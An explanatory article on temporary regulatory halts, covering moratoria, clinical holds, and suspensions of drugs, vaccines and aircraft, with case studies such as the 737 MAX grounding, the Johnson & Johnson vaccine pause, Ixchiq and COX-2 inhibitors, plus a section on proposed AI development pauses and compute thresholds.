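# Temporary halts in technology regulation: suspending one product or a whole industry

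## What is a temporary halt, and what can it cover?

A temporary halt is an order or agreement to stop an activity for a limited time, or until someone meets a stated condition. Governments and scientists have halted vaccines, airliners, genetic experiments and whaling, and in recent years people have proposed halts for artificial intelligence (AI). Drug regulators impose holds and suspensions, aviation authorities ground aircraft, diplomats declare moratoria, and people who write about AI mostly talk of a pause. Halts differ more in scope than in name, and can cover anything from a single batch of vaccine to every firm in an industry.

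The word moratorium comes from Roman law, where an emperor could defer a payment by edict. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve modern cases and defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. It places moratoria between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume as before, resume under new limits, or stay forbidden permanently.

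Drug-trial rules use a narrower definition. The European Union's regulation, which the Dutch research-ethics body CCMO quotes in *Temporary halt*, counts an interruption as a temporary halt only if the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) intends to resume. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes the same position in *When is a clinical trial halt not a clinical trial halt?* (2022) and distinguishes a halt from a "pause". A trial is only paused if it stops for lack of staff or supplies, or stops briefly while the sponsor works out whether a halt is needed. In the AI debate, by contrast, "pause" usually means the widest halt anyone is proposing.

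### Recalls, bans and refusals

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product already on the market that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers illegal and would take legal action over. A correction can be as small as a new label. Companies usually start recalls themselves, though the FDA can require them for some products, including medical devices. A halt stops future sales or uses, such as flights or injections. It may leave products already sold with their buyers, and a regulator can often order one on suspicion, before anyone has shown that a product is faulty.

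A permanent ban has no lifting condition, meaning that nothing anyone could show or do would end it. In practice, a moratorium can be hard to tell from a ban. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate, and found one whose terms for ending were so strict, or so vague, that it bordered on a ban. Its proponents used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably.

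A refusal to approve interrupts nothing, because the activity has not lawfully begun. Here too there is a common borderline case, the clinical hold. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* describes it as an order either to suspend a trial of an experimental medicine or to delay a proposed one. An order to delay works much like a refusal, except that it lasts only until the agency is satisfied with the company's answers to its listed objections.

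### The steps of scope

Roughly from narrowest to widest, a halt can cover:

- A batch. In March 2021 Austria suspended one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after a person developed multiple blood clots and died, as the European Medicines Agency reported in EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021).
- A product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights of two Boeing models, the 737-8 and 737-9 (the "737 MAX"), with the FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019).
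- A class of products sharing a design or mechanism. The European Union had a moratorium on authorizing genetically modified crops.
- A firm, or whoever is doing the work. The FDA can place a hold on a study or a study site on credible evidence that the investigator running it has committed serious violations of the trial rules.
- An activity. Biologists have worked under a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms.
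- An industry. Commercial whaling is the standard case, and like the crop and DNA examples it is among the twelve that Herzog and Parson studied.

A product-level suspension halts one named product or design, or one firm's operations. A class-wide halt covers all products that share the feature thought to cause the danger, and an industry-wide halt covers every firm engaged in an activity. These categories run only roughly from least to most disruptive, since stopping a firm that makes forty products may disrupt more than stopping a class of three products. A halt on an activity can also apply outside the industry. For example, a halt on a kind of experiment binds university laboratories as well as companies.

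The usual reason for extending a halt from one product to its whole class is that several products share a fault or hazard, so one failure is evidence about the others. Halting only one product usually raises concern about displacement, in which users, firms or researchers move to a substitute that is still allowed and may be no safer.

Regulators looking at the same evidence can choose different steps. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the whole AstraZeneca vaccine, while Austria and some other countries stopped only a single batch, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic authorities suspend use of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*. At that point, 22 cases of clotting had been reported among three million vaccinated people, a rate no higher than in the general population. Stopping a batch makes sense if the suspected fault arose in manufacture. Austria's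 regulator released the batch after laboratory re-analysis confirmed its quality, according to BASG's *Release of the temporarily put on hold vaccine batch* (2021). The re-analysis could not show whether the vaccine caused clots even when made as intended.

### Stage and territory

Naming a product or an industry doesn't specify whether a halt covers research, testing, sale, use, or the infrastructure that supports them. All eighteen climate-engineering proposals would suspend large-scale deployment, but they treat research differently. Some let it continue below a certain size, the strictest would stop even the smallest outdoor experiment, and a few are vague enough to cover laboratory work and computer modeling. Herzog and Parson point out that a halt based on a project's purpose would be hard to enforce, since two groups can run the same experiment for different reasons and an enforcer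 would have to tell them apart.

A halt can also cover only part of a stage. During a clinical hold on an ongoing trial, the FDA bars new participants from joining and receiving the drug. Patients already in the trial are expected to come off it too, but the agency can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. The FAA's order on the 737 MAX was a simpler halt at one stage, which prohibited operating the plane but not building it.

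Halts also vary in the territory they cover. The FAA's order applied to US airlines and to flights in US territory, and regulators in dozens of other countries had already acted on their own (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). Austria's order on the vaccine batch applied only in Austria, although the batch's million doses were spread across 17 EU countries.

A halt can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a growing number of US states and municipalities that are turning to moratoria on data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI depends. A town's moratorium can apply to every developer, but it restricts only construction, and a company may find a site in the next county.

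### The parts of a halt

Every halt has a trigger, someone with the power to order or agree to it, a scope, a duration and a condition for lifting it. Some orders leave one or two of these unstated.

The trigger is the event or finding that allows or requires the halt to begin. Some triggers are fixed in advance. For trials in healthy volunteers, the MHRA expects the trial plan to include rules that stop the study after one serious adverse reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or after severe reactions in two people. In other cases, officials judge the evidence as it arrives. The FAA (2019) told other countries' aviation authorities that it had acted on new information showing similarities between two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

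Whether a halt is obeyed depends partly on who has the power to order it. EU clinical trial law distinguishes a "temporary halt" by a sponsor from a "suspension" imposed by a member state. ACRP's *Clinical Trial Suspension* likens the suspension to the American clinical hold. In arms control there is often no outside authority, and Cleobury's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. Herzog and Parson observe that a group binding itself will often have only persuasion to keep its members in line, whereas an outside body may control money or have legal authority.

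A halt may last for a fixed term or until someone meets its lifting condition, which is what they must show or do before the halt ends. The 737 MAX order lasted about twenty months, from March 13, 2019 until the FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted it on November 18, 2020. Each aircraft in the existing US fleet still needed corrective action before it could fly again, and the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) also required airlines to complete new pilot training and maintenance. Other halts end by a procedural rule, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Before a halted UK drug trial can restart, the sponsor has to supply evidence that restarting is safe.

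Some lifting conditions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can establish whether an airline has modified an aircraft. Some of the proposed halts to climate engineering would end once the public had gained confidence, and the two sides of that dispute would probably not agree on when that had happened. A recent proposal for AI falls in between. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits on how far their models advance, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, a competitor. Much would depend on who decides whether a laboratory has reached the milestone.

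### AI terms

The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. A model learns from data through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that largely determine its output for a given input. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do this, so it matters whether a developer keeps the weights private or publishes them. Because training and inference are separate stages, an order could forbid new training and leave existing models in service, or shut off one model while its developer trains the next. The 2023 open letter, which Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objected to, called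 for a pause on training.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology does. People disagree about how to define the term more precisely. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival criteria based on relative capability, dangerous capability and the computing used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without setting a fixed number.

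Lawmakers have tended to prefer a numerical cutoff for deciding which AI models a rule covers. A compute threshold sets that cutoff by the amount of computing used in training, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). California's Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A developer can work out before training starts whether such a rule will apply. California's law requires the officials who review its definition every year to consider whether developers can do this and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

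Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that developers can make up for less training by spending more on inference, for example by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without meeting California's definition of a frontier model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute.

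Pachocki's limits would instead use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. This measure also has a gap because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

An AI development pause is an industry-wide halt on creating models beyond a stated level, so it would need a way to measure that level. The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 was instead a proposed ten-year halt on state laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike it from a spending bill (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025).

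## How do drug regulators stop one medicine?

The FDA halts trials of experimental medicines hundreds of times a year, but it very rarely suspends a medicine it has already approved. Its procedure for halting trials is also much more detailed than its procedure for suspending approvals.

### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One IND can cover several trials. The trials may begin if the agency raises no objection within 30 days, according to an internal FDA procedure. To stop them, the agency has to issue a clinical hold on one of the grounds listed in section 312.42 of its regulations.

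In phase 1, the first small trials in people, the FDA can impose a hold if participants face an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury. It can also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure describing the drug to them is misleading or incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It can also halt a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women only because they could have children. In phases 2 and 3, which are later and usually larger, the FDA can also impose a hold if a trial's design clearly can't meet its stated objectives.

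The FDA can therefore put a study on hold for lack of information, without showing that the drug is dangerous. It is up to the sponsor to supply the missing data. The agency can also hold a study for reasons unrelated to the drug's dangers, such as one that is loosely designed and is drawing patients away from a well-controlled study.

A complete hold stops all the clinical work under an application. According to ONS Voice, a publication for cancer nurses, a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one of several trials.

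Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, agency staff first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the director of the responsible review division usually issues the order, which can be given by telephone. The FDA then has up to 30 days to send a written explanation listing the trials covered and the reasons. The sponsor must answer every listed deficiency in a "complete response", and the agency then has 30 calendar days to reply. Congress made a written reply a legal requirement in 1997, according to an FDA notice.

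If the agency misses that deadline, the hold stays in force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), a sponsor can't restart a trial until the FDA says it may. A new trial, by contrast, can start if the FDA doesn't respond. A sponsor who disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the application inactive.

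### How often, why and for how long

Published figures on clinical holds are patchy. The public learns about individual cases from the companies, as *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, notes.

In 2012–13, the FDA's drug center put 125 of 1,410 applications on hold, or 9%, according to the consultancy Camargo's *Navigating Clinical Holds*. The agency lifted half of those holds within a year. The FDA's own study of cancer drugs found a similar rate, with holds on 75 of 956 products submitted from 2014 to 2017. Two-thirds of those holds came before a phase 1 trial had started, usually over safety, dosing plans or who could take part. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found a much higher rate for plant-based drugs, with about a quarter of applications put on hold or withdrawn at first review.

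The Wall Street Journal obtained totals for FDA holds through a freedom of information request, and the blog Awesome Capital (2024) reports them. The FDA imposed an average of 557 holds a year from 2011 to 2016, 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022. These totals are several times higher than Camargo's figure, presumably because the newspaper also counted holds on trials already under way and on products outside the drug center. Holds grew by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications grew by 43%, so the rise in applications explains much, but not all, of the increase.

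Product quality is the most common reason for a hold, followed by clinical and toxicology problems, according to ONS Voice. The FDA's examples include a drug with potentially hazardous impurities, a drug that won't stay chemically stable for the length of the trial, and a plan to dose all the participants at once with a drug that might cause an unpredictable acute reaction. A sponsor can fix the dosing plan by rewriting it, but new animal studies or a new manufacturing process would take much longer.

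### Imminent hazard: phenformin

The FDA can propose to withdraw a marketed drug's approval, but the company may keep selling the drug during the proceedings, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025). To stop sales in the meantime, the health secretary can suspend the approval immediately under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary has to make this decision personally. The company is entitled to an expedited hearing, which can take place after the suspension.

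No secretary had used this power before 1977, as the federal judge Corcoran noted in *Memorandum and Order*. The first drug suspended was phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body that killed about half of those who developed it. A consumer group petitioned for a suspension in April. In May the FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to start in October. Its staff estimated that phenformin would kill 4 to 60 patients a month, and that 10 to 700 people could die during the proceedings, which could take six to twelve months. The secretary suspended the drug on July 25.

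The secretary weighed how severe and how likely the harm would be during the withdrawal proceedings, and how likely the proceedings were to end in withdrawal. He also considered how losing the drug would affect patients, given the other treatments available, and whether a milder measure would protect the public. Because these criteria concern the harm a drug could do in the time ordinary proceedings take, a drug could be an imminent hazard without any sudden change in the evidence.

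The order gave companies 90 days to end general sales and allowed limited distribution to the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing among other things that the hazard couldn't be imminent because the data had been available for so long. Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that an imminent hazard didn't require a crisis, only a substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary process could finish. He also held that the secretary could phase the drug out gradually, and could act on phenformin first even if other drugs were equally hazardous.

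### Ixchiq

Vaccines and other biological products come under a separate rule, section 601.6. The FDA can suspend a license if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a basis for revoking it and that the product is therefore a danger to health. This test looks easier to meet than imminent hazard. The power is also easier to use, because the FDA commissioner has delegated the decision to the director of the agency's biologics center.

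A recent case is Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA approved it in November 2023 because it raised antibody levels, and required later studies to test whether it prevented disease. In May 2025, after reports of serious neurological and heart problems, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted the pause on August 6 and approved a label with stronger warnings (FDA, 2025), but suspended the license for everyone on August 22.

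The new evidence was four reports of serious cases abroad, which staff found in a database search on August 15. Three concerned people in their seventies or eighties. The fourth was a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure. He had symptoms that suggested meningitis or encephalitis, and was recovering. In *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*, Prasad, the director of the biologics center, argued that this case confirmed that the reaction could occur at any age for which the vaccine was licensed. The agency counted 32 serious cases after about 50,000 doses worldwide, with 21 hospitalizations and three deaths. Laboratory tests found the vaccine strain of the virus in five of these patients, one of whom had died.

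Those five cases are strong evidence that the vaccine can cause severe illness. It is harder to say whether it did more harm than good. The FDA had modeled people aged 12 to 64 who spend six months in an outbreak like the one on the island of Réunion in 2025. For every 100,000 doses, it estimated that the vaccine would prevent 41 hospitalizations, against 485 serious adverse events. However, Prasad cites seven reports among about 33,000 people under 65, or only 21 per 100,000. Reports tend to undercount real cases, and if half went unreported, the number of adverse events would about equal the number of hospitalizations prevented. For trips of up to four weeks, the FDA estimated that the vaccine would prevent only 7 hospitalizations, which makes it a poor choice at either rate of adverse events. The model also assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective, which no trial had shown, so the true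 benefit could be much smaller.

On August 21 the agency asked the manufacturer, Valneva, whether it would voluntarily stop distribution. Valneva didn't indicate that it would, and the suspension took effect at 1:35 the next afternoon. The FDA (2025) letter confirming the suspension required the company to notify distributors who had received the vaccine in the previous 60 days and to hand over its delivery records. Shipping more doses across state lines could be a crime.

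The other US chikungunya vaccine, Vimkunya, remained licensed and recommended, according to the Illinois health department's *FDA Suspends Biologics License for IXCHIQ (Chikungunya Vaccine, Live)* (2025). Vimkunya contains virus-like particles and no live virus, so it can't cause a vaccine-strain infection.

The letter set no end date and no conditions for lifting the suspension. Valneva sent a formal response and was still waiting for more information when, in January 2026, the FDA also put the vaccine's IND on clinical hold. A younger adult abroad had become seriously ill after receiving Ixchiq and two other vaccines together, though nobody had established the cause. Valneva then gave up on the US market (Valneva, 2026). The FDA revoked the license at the company's request and released the company from the follow-up studies it owed (*Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing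 Requirements and Commitment*, 2026). One of these was a randomized trial in at least 10,000 vaccinated people, which would have helped to establish how well the vaccine works and how often it harms people. Valneva still intended to run its planned studies, subject to talks with regulators.

Lawyers who follow the FDA saw the suspension as a departure from its usual practice. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects manufacturers to go to court if the agency regularly suspends products this way. An article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Vaccine Suspensions* describes the decision as part of a wider shift in US vaccine policy.

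### The European Union's two levels

The EU divides these powers between national and European authorities. The European Commission licenses many new medicines, including Ixchiq, for the whole bloc on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A member state can still suspend the use of such a medicine on its own territory if protecting health requires urgent action, but it must give the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day.

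In a referral, the EMA's expert committees review the evidence, and the Commission then makes a lasting decision that binds every EU member state. In urgent referrals for safety problems, the EMA's safety committee has 60 days to make its recommendation. Regulators can restrict a medicine during a review, as they did with the vaccine Ixchiq. The EMA opened its review on May 7, 2025, two days before the American pause, and immediately recommended that only people aged 12 to 64 receive the vaccine. On July 11 it announced that the restriction would end.

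US and European regulators first set nearly the same temporary age limit on Valneva's vaccine Ixchiq, and both later lifted it. Only the FDA went on to suspend the vaccine. Valneva lists it as approved in Europe and Canada for people aged 12 and over, and in the UK and Brazil for those aged 18 to 59.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

In April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. Vaccination sites stopped using it, although the agencies had not ordered a suspension. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) described six women aged 18 to 48 who had developed blood clots in the brain along with low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. This combination is called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS). Americans had received more than 6.8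 million doses by then.

One purpose of the pause was to alert doctors. The usual treatment for a clot is heparin, which can be dangerous for a patient with TTS, and a doctor who had never heard of the syndrome might well have given it.

The pause lasted ten days, from April 13 to April 23. By the end, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). The rate was 7.0 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million among older women. It was highest among women in their thirties, at 11.8 per million.

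The known rate continued to rise after the pause:

| Data as of | Cases | Doses or recipients | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2021 | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
| April 21, 2021 | 15 | 7.98 million | 1.9 |
| March 18, 2022 | 60 | about 18 million | 3.2 |

Part of the first increase comes from a wider definition, because all six original cases involved clots in the brain and three of the fifteen did not.

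To decide whether to resume, the CDC's vaccine advisers compared these cases with the harm the vaccine could prevent. They assumed that vaccination would resume at half its earlier pace. They estimated that, over six months, giving the vaccine to all adults would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths, against 26 expected cases of TTS. Restricting it to people aged 50 and over would reduce the expected cases to two but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths.

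The benefits outweighed the risks by much less for younger women. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six COVID-19 deaths and lead to seven cases of TTS, of which one or two would be fatal at the rate seen so far. Those figures compare getting this vaccine with getting none. A woman who could easily get a different vaccine had little reason to accept the risk.

The advisers voted 10–4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. Use could therefore resume with no age limit, but with a warning in the official fact sheets for vaccinators and recipients. The FDA and CDC had also used the ten days to teach clinicians how to recognize and treat the syndrome.

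These terms didn't last. In December 2021 the CDC's advisers recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's in most situations, Good Morning America reported. In May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to people who might be allergic to the alternatives or who would otherwise go unvaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *FDA limits J&J COVID vaccine as dose shortage looms*. By then, nine of the 60 people with confirmed cases had died. According to an Indian Health Service notice, the FDA acted because the rate of reported cases was not appreciably lower after a year of warnings, nobody knew what put a person at risk, and patients could deteriorate quickly even with prompt treatment.

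### Why the other vaccines continued

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a different technology, and the CDC had no reports of brain clots with low platelets after either of them. The suspected cause was the adenovirus, a modified virus that carries the vaccine's genetic material into the body. AstraZeneca's vaccine also uses one, and European doctors had seen similar cases after it, but the United States had not authorized it. A halt on all adenovirus-based COVID-19 vaccines would therefore have stopped only the same product.

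The pause on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine did little to slow vaccination because other vaccines were available. It accounted for less than 5% of the shots given by then, according to *Statement by Jeff Zients, White House COVID-19 Response Coordinator* (Zients, 2021). The government planned to distribute 28 million Pfizer and Moderna doses that week, enough to continue at three million vaccinations a day, and officials were helping to rebook people who had lost their appointments. In this case, regulators wanted people to switch, since the other vaccines showed no sign of the same problem.

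Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose and kept in an ordinary refrigerator, so other vaccines could not fully replace it for people who were hard to reach or unlikely to return for a second appointment. For them, the pause could mean ten more days without protection, a delay that national supply figures don't show.

### Did the pause put people off vaccination?

Critics feared that the pause would scare people away from COVID-19 vaccines in general. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) examined this effect using two large online surveys that ran from late March to mid-May 2021. The share of unvaccinated Americans who planned to delay or refuse vaccination grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely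 to be a major barrier to vaccination.

That is reassuring, but the trend is hard to interpret. Willing people were getting vaccinated, which would by itself raise the hesitant share of the unvaccinated. Only 5–7% of people who saw the surveys took part, and the surveys had no comparison group that had not experienced a pause.

Trends in hesitancy also differed between groups. Among Latino, Asian, and American Indian or Alaska Native respondents, hesitancy had been falling, but it rose during the pause, then fell again and leveled off. Responses also depended on trust in the health authorities. Where the pause made people less willing to be vaccinated, it did so for all COVID-19 vaccines, including those that no regulator had paused.

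Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed unvaccinated adults about the CDC's messages and estimated changes in hesitancy with counterfactual questions, which ask people how they would feel in different circumstances. They found gaps in what the public had understood about the pause. Salmon and colleagues found similar gaps. A third of their respondents hadn't heard of the pause, and fewer than half of those who had could say without prompting that blood clots were the reason.

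## When does one medicine's problem halt a whole class?

Regulators could limit the Johnson & Johnson pause to one vaccine because no other vaccine on the US market used an adenovirus. More often, several medicines work in the same way or contain the same component. A harm that comes from something they share is called a class effect. If regulators miss a class effect and halt only one medicine, patients switch to another medicine with the same risk. Halting the whole class over a problem that the other medicines don't share takes away treatments that were doing no harm.

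### Evidence for a class effect

The earliest reason to suspect a whole class of medicines is usually biological. If one medicine's harm plausibly comes from how it works or from one of its components, regulators have reason to suspect other medicines that share that mechanism or component before any of their users fall ill. But plausible explanations are easy to find, and some are wrong. Researchers had a neat explanation for why the COX-2 painkillers described below caused heart attacks, but the results of large trials did not fit it well.

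Cases in a second product are stronger evidence of a class-wide problem because they are harder to blame on one company's manufacturing or one unlucky group of patients. The evidence is strongest when the patients had no illness that could have caused the harm.

If a harm is more common at higher doses, the medicine is more likely to be the cause, and chance and the underlying disease are less likely explanations. Regulators may then be able to use a milder measure than a halt, such as a limit on the dose. But this is evidence about one product, and it applies to other medicines in the class only if there is reason to think they act in the same way.

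### Retroviral vectors, 2003

Children with severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), or "bubble boy disease", are born with almost no working immune system. Doctors at the Necker hospital in Paris treated some of them by removing blood stem cells, adding a working gene and returning the cells to the body. They carried the gene into the cells with a vector, a modified retrovirus that inserts its genetic material into the cell's DNA.

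In August 2002 a three-year-old boy whose gene therapy had succeeded developed a leukemia-like disease. The FDA then suspended three American trials of similar treatments for immune deficiencies. Officials thought the therapy was the likely cause, according to California Healthline's *FDA Halts Three Gene Therapy Trials After Patient Develops Cancer*. No gene therapy patient had developed cancer before, and the French and American trials for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) had only 14 patients in total.

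Then a second child in the French trial fell ill. The FDA learned of the case on December 20, Science (2003) reported. German officials heard the same day and within a day alerted the investigators running comparable trials, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France* (2003). On January 14, 2003, the FDA placed a clinical hold on all active trials that used retroviral vectors to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. BioWorld described this as a precaution that stopped the enrollment of new patients.

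The hold covered about 30 trials, or half of the 60 that used retroviruses and about 15% of all gene therapy trials under way. The other retroviral trials put genes into cells other than blood stem cells, and the FDA let them continue. This distinction made biological sense because a blood stem cell keeps dividing for years. If a retrovirus inserts itself beside a gene that controls growth and switches it on, the cell passes that change on to all its descendants, which gives a cancer many chances to develop.

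The FDA began to ease the halt in April 2003, after about three months. It had widened the halt because of two cases in a single trial, with none in any other disease, so it based the decision almost entirely on biological reasoning. The decision was supported over the next decade or so, when leukemia or a related blood disorder appeared in trials that used the same type of vector against two other inherited immune diseases, Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome and chronic granulomatous disease. Almost no patients treated for ADA deficiency, another such disease, developed these disorders. The treatments shared a hazard, but the risk varied greatly by disease.

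### Nerve growth factor antibodies, 2010–2015

Nerve growth factor is a protein that makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive. By 2010 several companies were testing antibodies that block it. Healio (2012) lists three: Pfizer's tanezumab, Janssen's fulranumab and Regeneron's REGN475.

In April 2010 the FDA learned of unexpected joint problems in people taking tanezumab for osteoarthritis. In June it put Pfizer's trials of the drug in osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain on hold. At this stage the halt covered only tanezumab. Osteoarthritis itself destroys joints, so the disease might have caused the problems.

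That explanation became less convincing in December, when Janssen reported that bone had died in the hip of a patient taking fulranumab. The patient was being treated for back pain and had no known history of osteoarthritis. By January 2011 the FDA had put all three antibodies on hold. The FDA explained in a 2012 paper for its advisers that the injuries were serious and irreversible, and appeared to be an effect of the whole class. The agency let studies proceed in patients with terminal cancer, presumably because they badly needed pain relief and were unlikely to live long enough to lose a joint.

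It took more than a year to work out how much of the damage came from the drugs. The FDA planned to consult its advisers in September 2011, but the manufacturers asked for more time to analyze their results. *Addendum to the Background Package for the March 12, 2012, AAC Meeting* (Hertz and Fields, 2012) describes the agency's two independent reviews of almost 500 joint replacements from the three companies' trials. The reviewers looked for rapid, unexpected destruction rather than the ordinary progress of arthritis.

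The advisers voted 21–0 that companies should continue to develop the antibodies for osteoarthritis pain, according to BioCentury's *Fulranumab regulatory update*. Joint destruction had been more common in patients who also took ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers. The advisers therefore proposed keeping those painkillers out of the trials and monitoring patients' joints more closely, for example with more MRI scans. They also voted 20–1 for studies in conditions where no existing product had been shown to relieve pain.

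After the vote, the FDA kept the hold on tanezumab until March 2015, nearly five years after first halting the drug. Mullard (2015), in *Drug developers reboot anti-NGF pain programmes*, attributes most of the delay after 2012 to preclinical (laboratory or animal) studies.

Pfizer then ran three more studies with the new safeguards. In 2021 FDA staff concluded that tanezumab caused both joint destruction and nerve damage, and found no convincing evidence that it relieved pain better than existing anti-inflammatory drugs. An advisory panel rejected it, as reported in Healio's *FDA panel rejects Pfizer's tanezumab for osteoarthritis pain over risk-benefit doubts* (2021), and Pfizer and its partner Eli Lilly abandoned the drug later that year. Regeneron had already stopped giving the higher doses of its own antibody in 2018 after a safety review. The FDA had been right to suspect the whole class.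 With hindsight, the long hold also deprived patients of little, because the one antibody that reached a panel offered only a modest benefit.

### COX-2 inhibitors, 2004–2005

Ibuprofen, naproxen and other nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) relieve pain by blocking two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Long-term use can cause bleeding in the stomach and gut. Companies hoped to reduce this bleeding with drugs that acted mainly on COX-2. Three of these COX-2 inhibitors were on the US market in 2004: Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra.

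Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004. In a long trial, the drug had roughly doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with a placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Worrying results for the other two drugs followed, and in February 2005 the FDA brought the question to a joint meeting of two advisory committees.

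*Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005), by two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman, then set out what the agency should do. In a trial of Celebrex in people prone to colon polyps, the risk rose with the dose, from 2.5 times that on placebo for patients taking 200 mg twice a day to 3.4 times for those taking 400 mg twice a day. But in a nearly identical trial, with 400 mg once a day, it was only 1.1 times. Bextra had no long-term trials. It had about doubled the risk in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery, and Jenkins and Seligman thought it reasonable to assume that it was no safer than the other two in long-term use.

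The obvious explanation for the extra risk was the feature that set these drugs apart, their selectivity for COX-2. If that were the cause, older NSAIDs should have been safer, and adding low-dose aspirin, which blocks COX-1, should have removed the extra risk. Several trials tested the aspirin prediction and found that the extra risk remained.

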